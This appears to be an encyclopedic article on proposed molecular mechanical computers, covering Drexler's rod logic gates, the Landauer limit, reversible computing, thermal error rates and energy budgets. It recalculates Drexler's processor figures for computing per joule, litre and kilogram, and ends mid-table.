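# Molecular nanocomputer designs and early estimates of superintelligent hardware density

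## Computing with moving parts, and the heat it must give off

A mechanical nanocomputer is a proposed computer whose parts, a few atoms wide, perform logic by moving and blocking one another. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the best-known scheme, rod logic, in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle later designed alternatives. Nobody has built such a machine. The designs drew attention because Drexler and others calculated that they could do many orders of magnitude more computing per watt or per kilogram than the chips of the time. Writers on artificial intelligence then used these figures to argue that physics allows machines far beyond the human mind. Judging the figures requires knowing how matter computes, how much heat it must give off in doing so, and what counts as an "operation".

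### Bits, gates and processors

A bit has one of two values, so any object with two distinguishable, lasting states can hold one. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer described a particle that sits in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right, and the hill keeps it in place. An electronic chip represents a bit with a high or low voltage, and a sliding rod can represent one with its position, forward or back.

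A logic gate is a device whose output bit depends on its input bits in a fixed way. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and NOT reverses a bit. NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and every other gate can be built from it. Seet's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Design and Simulation of Reversible Molecular Mechanical Logic Gates and Circuits* (2022), shows how to build the first three. A NAND acts as NOT when both its inputs receive the same bit. A NAND followed by a NOT acts as AND, and a NAND with a NOT on each input acts as OR. Nine NAND gates can add two binary digits and a carry from the column to the right, and a row of 32 such adders sums two 32-bit numbers.

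Turning an adder into a processor requires registers, which hold bits from one clock cycle to the next. In each cycle, the gates compute new values from the registers' contents, and the registers store the results. With more gates to select the next operation, and a memory, the machine can run any program. Such a machine can be small, as the Intel 4004, an early single-chip processor from 1971, had 2,300 transistors.

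Computing does not require electricity. As Freitas (1999) recounts in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine, a calculator made of brass gear wheels, in 1821, and historians completed a working one in 1991. Babbage's later Analytical Engine, which nobody has finished, was to be a general-purpose, programmable mechanical computer with a memory and a separate processing unit. In the 1840s Thomas Fowler built a calculator out of sliding wooden rods, each with three possible positions. Drexler's rods are about a nanometre wide and have two positions. His counterpart of the transistor is the interlock, where two rods cross and their knobs can block each other.

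### The price of forgetting a bit

Heat makes every part of a molecular computer shake, with a typical energy of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joule per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joule, or 4.1 zeptojoules (zJ). Drexler calls the zeptojoule a milliattojoule (maJ).

Thermal motion causes errors. The chance that a random kick carries the particle over a hill of height E falls off as exp(−E/kT), which is about one in 22,000 for a hill of 10 kT and about one in 2 × 10^17 for a hill of 40 kT. A memory of atomic size can still be reliable, because hills at that scale can be high enough. Landauer remarked in a note to his paper that the position of a single particle can store information at room temperature, provided the barrier to its motion is several electronvolts. One electronvolt is about 39 kT at that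 temperature.

The energy spent pushing the particle over the hill need not all become heat, because a braking force on the way down can recover it, much as a compressed spring returns the work of compressing it. Landauer asked how much energy a computer must still lose. He considered an operation he called RESTORE TO ONE, which leaves the particle in the right-hand valley wherever it began. An operator who knows the starting position can do this without losing energy, by leaving the particle alone if it is on the right and pushing and then braking it if it is on the left. A computer, however, normally applies the same push whatever the data, and Landauer showed that no single push can do the job without friction. If one could, then in the reversed process a particle starting at rest in the same spot, under the same force, would sometimes end up on the left and sometimes on the right, which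 the laws of mechanics do not allow.

The size of the loss follows from entropy, which statistical physics defines as k ln W, with W the number of states a system may be in. Resetting a random bit halves W, so the entropy of the bit falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least an equal rise elsewhere, in the form of heat:

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J = 2.9 zJ

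This is the Landauer limit. Landauer presented it as a minimum and said his reasoning did not guarantee that a device could reach it. Seet notes that experimenters have since demonstrated the principle in the laboratory.

The limit applies to each bit of information lost, not to each gate. An AND gate that discards two random input bits and keeps one output bit loses 1.19 bits on average, so it must give off at least 0.82 kT of heat, or 3.4 zJ. Landauer gave 1.18 kT for an equivalent case, but that number is the loss in bits. He left out the conversion to natural logarithms, which he used everywhere else. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input.

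### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought that a useful computer could not consist entirely of steps that lose no information, though he saw that individual gates could work this way. He described a three-bit device, now called the Toffoli gate, that leaves bits p and q alone and flips bit r if p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q. Each of the eight possible starting patterns leads to a different final pattern, so the start can always be worked out from the result and the Landauer limit does not apply. But every AND uses up a fresh 0 and leaves behind an unwanted bit. A long program fills the machine with these bits, and clearing them gives off the heat that the gate had avoided.

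Twelve years later, *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed how to avoid this. Suppose, for example, that a machine must compute A AND B AND C and has two spare bits, s and t, both 0.

1. Apply Landauer's device to A, B and s. Now s holds A AND B.
2. Apply it to s, C and t. Now t holds the answer, and s is rubbish.
3. Apply it to A, B and s again. If A and B are both 1, s flips from 1 back to 0; if they are not, s was 0 and stays 0.

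The machine finishes with its inputs, the answer and a clean spare bit, and it has erased nothing. It could undo s because A and B still determined the value of s.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proved the general case for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His machine records each step, copies the finished output onto blank tape (copying onto a blank loses no information), and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the record to blank. It takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary machine and has to keep its input. It may also need a great deal of temporary storage, though splitting a long job into segments reduces this. Bennett concluded that a physical computer might do useful work at useful speed while giving off considerably less than kT per step, and he gave the copying of genes into messenger RNA in cells as a natural example of this kind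 of process.

This makes near-zero loss possible in principle but does not ensure it. A real NOT gate on a silicon chip loses no information, yet it still wastes its switching energy, as Seet points out. To approach zero loss, a device must also move slowly and be free of any friction that persists at low speed. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, observed that electronic computers dissipate vastly more than kT to keep volatile memory stable, to synchronise and clean up signals, and to switch as fast as possible. He contrasted them with the idealised models of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, which compute at finite speed with no dissipation and no errors. A nanomechanical computer would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much its parts rub and vibrate.

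### What counts as an operation

Three units of computation are common in the literature. A gate operation is one switching of one logic gate. An instruction is one processor command, such as "add these two numbers". A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers written in the computer's version of scientific notation.

A single instruction or FLOP takes many gate operations, and the number varies widely. By the count given above, a 32-bit addition takes 288 NAND operations in the adder alone. Long multiplication of two 24-bit numbers, the core of a single-precision FLOP, takes around 6,000. A processor also switches gates to fetch, decode and route each instruction, and if the count includes every gate in the machine, it can reach a million per instruction.

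Drexler's benchmark processor, in the summary that Freitas gives, makes a good test. It has 10^6 interlocks, runs at about 10^9 instructions per second, consumes about 60 nanowatts, weighs about 10^-16 kilogram and fills a cube 400 nanometres on a side. Dividing these numbers into one another gives two quite different-looking machines:

| What one counts | Per second | Per joule | Per second per kilogram | Per second per cubic centimetre |
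|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Gate operations, if every gate switches once per cycle | 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^28 |

The "per joule" column is equivalent to operations per second per watt, because a watt is a joule per second. Freitas rounds the instruction figure to 2 × 10^4 operations per second per picowatt. He also gives the heat per gate per cycle as 0.013 zJ, which inverts to 7.7 × 10^22 operations per joule. That is about four and a half million times the instruction figure, because it counts gate operations and leaves out the registers and everything else that consumes power. All of these can be reported as "operations per second per watt", and all describe one design. Freitas also calls 10^9 operations a second a gigaflop, which treats each instruction as a floating-point operation. Comparing a nanocomputer with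 a chip or a brain is meaningful only if both are measured in the same kind of operation.

The 0.013 zJ estimate is also more than 200 times below the Landauer limit. It is consistent with the limit because the limit applies to erasure, which Drexler's gates can avoid, but it depends on the reversibility argument being sound.

Figures per kilogram and per cubic centimetre describe the processor by itself and do not always scale up. A cubic centimetre packed solid with these processors would give off nearly a megawatt of heat, so the usable density depends on how fast coolant can carry that heat away.

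### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

Nobody can mill a rod one nanometre wide, so the proposals for such computers came with a proposal for making them. Ordinary chemistry relies on thermal motion to bring molecules together in the right orientation. In mechanosynthesis, a device holds and positions the reacting molecules, and so determines where each bond forms. Molecular manufacturing means using molecular machines that work this way to build products to atomic specification. Drexler assumed the products would be made of diamondoid, a family of stiff, densely bonded solids resembling diamond.

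Histories of the subject usually begin with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the molecular level. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed starting with molecules instead. Living cells already contain molecular machinery, so chemists could learn to design new proteins, assemble them into machines that position reactive molecules, and use those machines to build a second generation from tougher, fully bonded structures. Drexler argued that designing a protein that folds predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can choose easy cases.

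Computing took up only a few paragraphs of that paper. Drexler mentioned molecular machinery modelled on Babbage's engine but called it "a crude approach" compared with schemes that would represent bits with protons or electrons. He also made a first estimate of density, based on a cube 0.1 micrometre on a side with about 10^8 atoms. Such a cube could very likely hold a bit or perform a logic operation and pass signals to its neighbours, which puts at least 10^15 active elements in a cubic centimetre. The estimate did not cover the speed or heat output of the whole machine.

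He nevertheless analysed the crude approach in detail. According to Freitas, one reason to prefer it is that mechanical designs are easier to understand and model than most nanoelectronic ones. Electronic devices, which move electrons instead of whole atoms, might still switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. On that view, a mechanical design gives a conservative estimate of what molecular hardware could do, provided someone can make it.

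In 1986 Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers. Its central device was the assembler, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare to an industrial robot that holds and positions reactive molecules. Some assemblers would also copy themselves. Drexler's paper on rod logic followed in 1988. He set out the physics in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. The thesis became *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book with chapters on energy dissipation, mechanosynthesis and nanomechanical computers, and most later estimates go back to it. Merkle published his own mechanical designs in the same period. Thirty years after *Nanosystems*, Seet was still testing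 molecular mechanical gates in a computer simulation.

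## How a rod logic gate works, errs and loses energy

Drexler's fullest account of rod logic is a chapter of his 1991 thesis that became chapter 12 of *Nanosystems*. Most of its calculations concern a single moving part, the logic rod, a stiff bar about 1 nanometre wide that slides lengthwise in a channel through a solid housing. The example rod is 66 nanometres long and weighs 1.9 × 10^-22 kilogram, about as much as 9,500 carbon atoms. It crosses 32 other rods at right angles, 16 that supply its inputs and 16 that receive its output. Each crossing is an interlock and takes up about 16 cubic nanometres. The rod switches in 0.1 nanosecond and reaches a speed of about 16 metres per second, which corresponds to a smooth movement of roughly one nanometre.

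### One gate through a cycle

Rod logic computes with knobs along the rods. At each crossing, one rod carries a gate knob and the other a probe knob. The gate knob blocks the probe knob's path when its rod is in one position and leaves it clear in the other. The example rod has probe knobs where it crosses its input rods and gate knobs where it crosses the rods it can block, so it is the output of one gate and an input to sixteen others.

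A NAND gate with two inputs, A and B, needs three rods. When the cycle begins, each input rod is already forward for a 1 or back for a 0, and springs hold it in place. A gate knob on each input rod blocks the output rod when the input rod is back and clears it when the input rod is forward.

A clock then moves the output rod's driver forward. The driver makes the same stroke every cycle, whatever the data, and pushes on the rod through a drive spring between them. If A and B are both forward, nothing obstructs the output rod, and it slides about a nanometre until its alignment knob, which can travel only between two stops in the housing, reaches the forward stop. The drive spring then holds it there. If either input rod is back, one of the output rod's probe knobs hits a gate knob and the rod stays where it is. The driver still completes its stroke by compressing the drive spring.

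The output rod therefore moves only when both inputs are 1. The gate is a NAND if a forward output rod represents 0 to the following gates and a stationary one represents 1. To achieve this, the designer places the output rod's gate knobs so that they block the crossing rods when the output rod is forward and stand clear when it is back. Shifting those knobs along the rod swaps the two values and makes the gate an AND. More inputs require only more probe knobs. A rod with sixteen inputs moves only if all sixteen gate knobs are out of the way, much as current flows through switches in series only if every switch is closed.

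Once the gates further along have used the result, the driver withdraws. A reset spring at the other end of the rod pushes it back and presses the alignment knob against the rear stop, so the rod is ready for the next cycle.

Drexler also described gates that work by pushing instead of blocking. In the OR gate that Freitas illustrates, a linkage lets any input rod displace the output rod without disturbing the other inputs. Freitas reports that in 1996 researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size and cycled it with an atomic force microscope, which probes and pushes surfaces with a fine tip. They noted in their paper that the latch resembled this OR gate. It was a single device that the microscope had to operate, and its parts were far larger than those in Drexler's designs.

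### How often thermal motion causes an error

At room temperature, thermal motion would move a free rod of this mass back and forth along its channel at about 5 metres per second, a third of the top speed that the driver gives it. Momentum therefore cannot reliably deliver a rod to the right place, so springs have to press it against a stop and hold it there until the next rods have read it. A misreading occurs if thermal motion has displaced a knob far enough at that moment to block a path that should be open, or to open one that should be blocked. Drexler took the necessary displacement, Δx, to be 0.7 nanometre.

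The rod as a whole can drift away from its stop. If a force F presses the alignment knob against the stop, moving the knob a distance Δx away takes an energy FΔx, and the chance of finding it at least that far away is exp(−FΔx/kT). Drexler assumed an aligning force of 1 nanonewton, a modest load, since breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes several times as much. The energy is then 700 zJ, or 169 kT, and the chance is about 10^-73.

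The rod also stretches and shrinks, so a knob far from the alignment knob can be out of place even when the alignment knob is not. The stretching follows a bell curve, with a spread s of 0.023 nanometre in Drexler's example. If the rod happens to have stretched by y in the wrong direction, the alignment knob needs to drift only Δx − y to cause an error, which multiplies the chance by exp(Fy/kT). Averaging that factor over the bell curve gives exp((Fs/kT)²/2), so the whole probability is

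P ≈ exp(−FΔx/kT + (Fs/kT)²/2)

With these numbers the second term is about 15, the exponent is −154, and P is about 10^-67.

The force multiplies the distance in the first term, so halving the force to 0.5 nanonewton raises the error probability to about 10^-35. Stiffness sets the spread, because s² equals kT divided by the stiffness. A spread of 0.023 nanometre corresponds to a stiffness of about 8 newtons per metre. A rod a quarter as stiff would have twice the spread and an error probability of about 10^-47. Beyond about 5 nanonewtons, pressing harder would not reduce the error probability further, because the most likely error would then be one in which the alignment knob stays at its stop and the rod itself stretches the full 0.7 nanometre.

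Drexler had earlier designed for an error rate of 10^-12. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, a message to an online discussion group, explained that this was only a target and that small changes would improve on it enormously. Doubling the size of the parts doubles their stiffness, which would lower the error rate from 10^-12 to well below 10^-24. Cooling the machine to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, cuts thermal noise almost fourfold and would bring the rate far below 10^-40. Giving each rod fewer inputs and outputs also helps, because a shorter rod stretches less. Merkle thought designers should weigh the error rate against speed and simplicity, since gates that err more often can be faster and simpler but require the rest of the machine to detect and correct more errors.

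The benchmark processor performs 10^15 gate operations a second. With an error probability of 10^-12 per operation, it would make a thousand errors a second and be useless without constant correction. At 10^-67, it would make one error in about 10^44 years, and some fault outside the calculation, such as a manufacturing defect or a bond broken by background radiation, would stop the machine before thermal displacement caused an error. Even with half the force and twice the spread, the probability is still only about 10^-30.

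### Where the energy goes

Drexler estimated four losses for each movement of the example rod.

The largest energy loss comes from vibration. A push travels along a rod at about the speed of sound, which Freitas puts at roughly 10,000 metres per second in diamond, so it crosses 66 nanometres in about 7 picoseconds. Switching takes fifteen times as long, so the rod moves almost as one piece. The changing push still causes some vibration, which turns into heat. Drexler estimated this loss at 0.56 zJ.

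The next loss is thermoelastic. Squeezing a solid warms it slightly, and stretching cools it. If some of that heat flows away before the load is removed, the solid returns a little less work than it took in. Drexler's upper estimate for this loss was 0.41 zJ.

The remaining losses come from friction. When two smooth surfaces slide past each other, each scatters the other's thermal vibrations, which causes phonon drag, a resistance proportional to speed. The rod loses 0.05 zJ to this drag as it slides in its channel. The cam, a sloping surface that turns the clock's motion into the driver's stroke, loses about 0.06 zJ.

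Resetting the rod dissipates the same amount of energy again, bringing the total to about 2 zJ per cycle. Drexler divided this by 16 to get the loss per interlock, because the rod takes part in 32 interlocks and shares each with another rod.

| Loss | One movement (zJ) | Movement and reset (zJ) | Per interlock (zJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.070 |
| Thermoelastic loss (upper estimate) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.051 |
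| Rod drag | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Cam drag | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1.08 | 2.16 | 0.135 |

The rounded result is about 0.13 zJ per interlock per cycle, or 0.03 kT at room temperature. Freitas gives 0.013 zJ, ten times less, and a matching 0.003 kT in his discussion of reversible computers. Both of his figures appear to come from a misplaced decimal point in the thesis. The corrected value is about 22 times below the Landauer limit, rather than more than 200 times below it, and yields 7.7 × 10^21 gate operations per joule. The error also affects estimates for whole processors. If every interlock in the benchmark processor switched in every cycle, the logic alone would give off 130 nanowatts, more than twice the 60 nanowatts Freitas reports for the whole processor.

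Two years before Drexler's thesis, Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, estimated that rod logic loses about 1 zJ per interlock operation. He compared it with the parametric quantron, a superconducting device proposed by Konstantin Likharev, which would lose only 0.001 zJ while switching in a nanosecond at 4 kelvin. Because kT is 75 times smaller at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, this loss is about 0.02 kT, close to Drexler's 0.03 kT. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 74 units of work to move one unit of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, which raises the quantron's total loss to about 0.075 zJ per operation. On these figures, it is within a factor of two of Drexler's estimate for rod logic.

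*Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives a common explanation of why designers later moved away from sliding rods. It states that friction in the sleeve bearings dominated the losses in Drexler's scheme, and that Merkle's later designs removed those bearings. But in Drexler's own budget for a rod, shown in the table, sliding friction accounts for only about a tenth of the loss, and vibration for half. The explanation could still be right for a complete machine, or for real surfaces that slide less easily than Drexler assumed.

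All four losses shrink if the rod moves more slowly. Drag, for example, is proportional to speed, so moving the rod the same distance in twice the time halves the energy lost to drag. Freitas reports that every loss Drexler identified in the logic approaches zero as the motion slows. A designer can therefore reduce heat by lowering the clock speed, as long as no friction persists at low speed.

### Stopping a rod without wasting its motion

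At top speed the example rod carries about 24 zJ of kinetic energy, or 6 kT, and it has to stop 0.05 nanosecond later. If all of that energy turned into heat on both the outward and return movements, the loss would be 49 zJ per cycle, or 3 zJ per interlock. That is slightly above the Landauer limit and would eliminate the design's advantage. Drexler allows a loss of about 1 zJ per movement, so the machine must recover more than 95 per cent of the rod's kinetic energy. The drivers do this by slowing the rod smoothly and recovering its energy, and the benchmark processor includes a flywheel to store energy between strokes.

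Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) argue in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* that earlier nanomechanical designs have kinetic energies much higher than kT at practical speeds, and that springs would recover that energy poorly. The usual measure of how well an oscillator retains energy is its Q factor, which is its energy divided by the energy it loses in each radian of its swing (a full swing is 2π radians). The tiny vibrating arms of atomic force microscopes reach a Q of 1,000 to 10,000 at 10 to 100 megahertz in ultra-high vacuum, and around 100 at 5 to 50 kilohertz in ordinary air.

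Drexler's rod needs a lower Q, about 70. Starting and stopping in 0.1 nanosecond is equivalent to half a swing at 5 gigahertz, during which the rod would lose 1.08 zJ out of 24. But as Seet and colleagues point out, microscope arms are made to vibrate well, while logic gates are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly elastic, and Q generally falls as frequency rises. The rod would work at fifty times the highest frequency in their comparison. This evidence makes the rod's energy budget plausible, but no measurement of a comparable part supports it.

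Their own design uses parts so light that little kinetic energy needs recovering. They simulated a NAND gate built from rigid clusters of beads, each bead standing for a small group of atoms, and included random thermal kicks and air drag. A rotating dipole served as the clock and worked a clutch that passed bits from one part to the next. Even at 2.87 gigahertz, a gate and its drivers had at most 0.3 kT more kinetic energy than thermal motion alone would give them. However, lighter and smaller parts sit closer together and rub more. Gates connected directly to one another also made too many errors, so the team used separately timed controls and signal boosters to build a working half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits. In rod logic, every rod has its own driver and its own stops, which restore the signal at each step. The simulation supports the general idea that a mechanical gate can work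 reliably amid thermal noise while losing little energy, but it did not test Drexler's rods, and its beads do not represent any particular molecule.

### Why the loss can fall below the Landauer limit

A NAND gate escapes the Landauer limit only if it preserves both input bits, as Seet notes of AND. Rod logic does this without extra parts because the output rod's movement depends on the positions of the input rods but doesn't change them. The inputs A and B therefore remain alongside the result.

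To limit energy loss, the machine resets its rods in the reverse of the order in which it set them, so that each driver retraces its stroke against the same obstacles. Suppose that B is 0 and blocks the output rod. The compressed drive spring then holds a good deal of energy, 500 zJ if its force has built up steadily to 1 nanonewton over a nanometre. If the output rod's driver withdraws while B is still in place, the spring expands against the driver and returns the energy. If B moved out of the way first, the spring would shoot the output rod forward, and much of its energy would turn into vibration and heat.

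Landauer had argued that a uniform push cannot reset an unknown bit without losing energy. Drexler's drivers push every rod the same way regardless of its value, but the bits they reset are not unknown in the relevant sense, because the input rods that determined them are still in position and steer each output rod back along the path it took. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* describes the scheme as "conditionally reversible" logic. It loses no information provided that each output rod starts from its rest position and its inputs stay fixed until it has returned.

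Freitas calls this arrangement a retractile cascade. Like Bennett's machine, it copies the result and then runs backwards, so the Landauer limit applies only where the register that receives the copy erases an old value. Freitas estimates that an ordinary architecture erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, which dissipates at least 0.3 to 2.9 zJ at room temperature, while a retractile one might erase fewer than one bit in 10,000 gate operations. Drexler's estimate of 0.13 zJ is below the ordinary range, so it depends on the order in which the rods reset. Resetting in this order takes longer, because each rod must hold its position until all the rods that depend on it have moved and returned.

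### A rod without atoms

Drexler made these calculations without deciding where the atoms of the rod would go. He used what he called a modified continuum model. A continuum model treats an object as a smooth solid with a certain density and stiffness and ignores its atoms, as engineers routinely do with a steel beam. This works badly for a bar 1 nanometre wide, because a large share of its atoms lie at the surface, where they take up room but add little stiffness. With Drexler's correction for the surface, the rod in the error calculation has a stiffness of 8 newtons per metre, about half that of a solid diamond bar of the same length and width.

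The model gives a rod's size, mass and stiffness, from which Drexler could calculate its speed, stretching and vibration. It leaves out the arrangement of atoms in the rod, the shape of the knobs and how they bond to the rod, the pattern of atoms on the sliding surfaces, and the structure of the springs and cams. It also doesn't explain how to make these parts. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* calls this the main problem with both Drexler's and Merkle's rod logic designs, because building them would apparently require a fast, general and atomically precise manufacturing technology that may not exist for decades.

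Drexler's approach is reasonable for estimating possible performance, because many arrangements of atoms could give a rod of roughly the right size and stiffness. The error rate in particular does not depend on fine detail. The energy loss is more sensitive to it, but even if drag on the rod and cam were ten times as high as Drexler estimated, the total would only double, to about 0.26 zJ per interlock. If drag were a hundred times as high, the total would reach about 1.5 zJ, half the Landauer limit. Another kind of friction would add more to the loss. Where the atoms of a rod line up with those of its channel, the rod has to move over a row of small bumps. If it jerks from one bump to the next, it loses energy at each jump, however slowly the driver pushes. A model with perfectly smooth surfaces has no bumps, so only a design that specifies the atoms can show whether a real rod would slide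 the way Drexler assumed.

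## From gate to processor: Drexler's estimates per watt, per litre and per kilogram

Besides gates, the computer needs registers, a clock to move the rods in the right order, and a motor to replace the energy the rods lose. Drexler sketched these parts in the rest of his thesis chapter, combined them into a small processor, and estimated its speed, power and mass. He divided those estimates by one another to get his figures for computing per watt, per litre and per kilogram.

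### Storing a bit and erasing it

The register is the part of the machine that cannot avoid the Landauer limit. Freitas describes a simplified version of Drexler's register, which fits into about 40 cubic nanometres, the volume of two and a half interlocks. It holds a small ball in a chamber with two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, separated by a movable barrier. A rod backed by a spring enters from the 1 end, and the input rod, which carries the new bit, enters from the 0 end. Replacing an old bit takes five steps.

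1. The barrier drops, and thermal motion carries the ball back and forth through both halves.
2. The spring rod advances and squeezes the ball into the 0 half. The register now holds 0, whatever it held before.
3. If the new bit is 1, the input rod advances and pushes the ball back into the 1 half, against the spring. If the new bit is 0, the input rod stays where it is.
4. The barrier rises and traps the ball.
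5. The spring rod withdraws, and the register holds the new bit.

When the spring relaxes in step 5, it returns the work the input rod did in step 3, but the work done in step 2 is lost as heat. In that step the ball keeps knocking against the advancing rod, much as a one-molecule gas would push against a piston, so halving the ball's space takes kT ln 2 of work.

Landauer predicted this loss for a mechanism that treats both old values alike. When the barrier drops in step 1, the ball spreads out without pushing anything, so the mechanism recovers none of the work.

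Drexler estimated that each register loses about 4.4 zJ per cycle, 2.9 zJ from erasure and 1.5 zJ from its moving parts. The loss from the moving parts should shrink if they move more slowly. Overwriting one bit therefore takes about as much energy as operating 34 interlocks at 0.13 zJ each.

### Logic arrays, clock and motor

Between the registers, the rods form programmable logic arrays, which can compute any function of their input bits because any such function can be written as an OR of ANDs. XOR, for example, gives 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, so it equals (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). An array computes it with three sets of rods that move one after another.

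1. Four input rods carry A, B and their opposites.
2. Two rods cross the inputs. One computes the NAND of A and NOT B, and the other the NAND of NOT A and B.
3. An output rod crosses those two and computes the NAND of their results, which is 1 if either of the original ANDs is 1.

The designer sets the array's function by choosing which crossings have knobs. If registers store the outputs and feed them back as inputs, the array moves from one stored state to the next each clock cycle. According to Freitas, much of a processor's control circuitry can consist of loops like this.

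Drexler's clock cycle lasts 1.2 nanoseconds. Three sets of rods each move out and back, which takes half the cycle at 0.1 nanosecond per movement. The other half is left for the registers and for holding rods still while the next set reads them. This gives about 830 million cycles a second, which Drexler rounded up to 1,000 million instructions per second.

That rounding is harmless, but it also assumes that the processor finishes an instruction in every cycle, which is difficult. In a simple 32-bit adder, the carry passes through all 32 columns in turn, with at least two gates in each. At 0.1 nanosecond per gate, this takes at least 6.4 nanoseconds, or more than five cycles. A processor can still average one addition per cycle if it overlaps successive additions or passes the carry along faster. The computing chapter of *Nanosystems* treats carry chains separately.

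The power supply consists of an electric motor and a flywheel. The flywheel is needed because the clock temporarily supplies the rods with far more energy than they dissipate. The compressed drive spring of a blocked rod can store about 500 zJ. If half of the processor's 100,000 rods are blocked, their springs store about 25,000 attojoules (1 attojoule is 1,000 zJ), which they return when the rods reset. This amount varies from cycle to cycle because the number of blocked rods depends on the data, and the flywheel evens out the variation.

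The losses counted so far total less than 200 aJ per cycle. If the springs, cams and flywheel failed to return just 1 per cent of the energy they handle, they would lose another 250 aJ. The processor's efficiency therefore depends on a very good drive mechanism as well as on low friction in the rods.

The motor is electrostatic, meaning that electrodes pull on charges carried by the rim of a rotor. *Nanosystems* puts the power density of such motors above 10^15 watts per cubic metre, in a passage that appears in *More energy*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology. At that density, a 60-nanowatt motor is a cube about 39 nanometres on a side and takes up a thousandth of the processor's volume. Drexler added that cooling would presumably rule out running a whole cubic metre of them continuously.

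### The reference processor and its arithmetic

Drexler's reference processor has 10^6 interlocks, 10^5 logic rods and 10^4 registers in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. At 16 cubic nanometres per interlock and 40 per register, the logic and registers fill about 1.6 × 10^7 cubic nanometres. The cube's volume is 6.4 × 10^7 cubic nanometres, leaving roughly three-quarters for the clock's drive rods, the flywheel, the motor and other parts. Freitas applied the same component sizes to a much simpler machine with 2,000 interlocks and 100 registers, about as complex as the Intel 4004. It would fit into a cube 33 nanometres on a side.

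The processor's power follows from the losses per part. In the thesis, Drexler used 0.03 zJ per interlock at this point:

- 10^6 interlocks × 0.03 zJ = 30 aJ per cycle
- 10^4 registers × 4.4 zJ = 44 aJ per cycle
- 74 aJ in total, which over 1.2 nanoseconds is 62 nanowatts

The thesis contains several slips here. A few pages earlier, it gives the loss per interlock as 0.013 zJ, and neither that figure nor the 0.03 agrees with the 0.13 zJ that follows from the rod calculation. The 0.03 may come from a confusion of units, because 0.13 zJ is 0.03 kT. Drexler also gave the power as about 90 nanowatts, although his own energy and clock cycle imply 62. The mass he gave, 1.6 × 10^-17 kilogram, would make the processor a quarter as dense as water. The density he assumed, about 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, implies 1.3 × 10^-16 kilogram.

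| Quantity | In the thesis | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per interlock per cycle | 0.013 zJ, later 0.03 zJ | 0.13 zJ |
| Loss per processor per cycle | 74 aJ | 174 aJ |
| Power | about 90 nW | 62 nW from 74 aJ, 145 nW from 174 aJ |
| Mass | 1.6 × 10^-17 kg | 1.3 × 10^-16 kg |

Freitas's figures of 60 nanowatts and 10^-16 kilogram come from *Nanosystems*, so Drexler seems to have corrected the power and mass for the book, but the figure of 0.013 zJ per gate stayed the same.

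The mass slip matters most for anyone who quotes the thesis directly, since it makes computing per kilogram eight times too high. The slip in the interlock loss raises the power only 2.3 times, from 62 to 145 nanowatts, because the registers' share doesn't change. It also shifts the main source of heat from erasure in the registers, which produce 60 per cent of the heat at 0.03 zJ, to the logic, which produces 75 per cent at 0.13 zJ.

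This affects how much the machine would gain from a slower clock. Suppose every loss except erasure falls in proportion to speed. Running ten times slower would then cut the logic's 130 aJ to 13 aJ and leave the registers at about 30 aJ. Each instruction would use about 43 aJ, a quarter of the original 174 aJ. The same change would cut Drexler's 74 aJ by only a little more than half.

As long as the processor overwrites 10^4 registers per cycle, no improvement in the mechanism can reduce the energy below 29 aJ per cycle. That floor corresponds to 3.4 × 10^16 instructions per joule, only twice the usual figure for Drexler's design. Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction by at least a factor of 100, but with a slower clock. A hundredfold reduction from 174 aJ would require the machine to erase fewer than about 600 bits per instruction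 instead of 10,000. The processor would therefore need registers that work differently, as well as slower rods.

### Instructions per joule, per litre and per kilogram

Each headline figure is the processor's speed, 10^9 instructions a second, divided by its power (60 × 10^-9 watt), its volume (6.4 × 10^-17 litre) or its mass (1.3 × 10^-16 kilogram). The table gives the results, followed by those recalculated with 0.13 zJ per interlock and the unrounded clock speed of 830 million cycles a second.

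| | Drexler's rounded processor (60 nW) | Recalculated processor (145 nW) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per joule | 1.7 × 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^15 |
| Instructions per second per litre, packed solid | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
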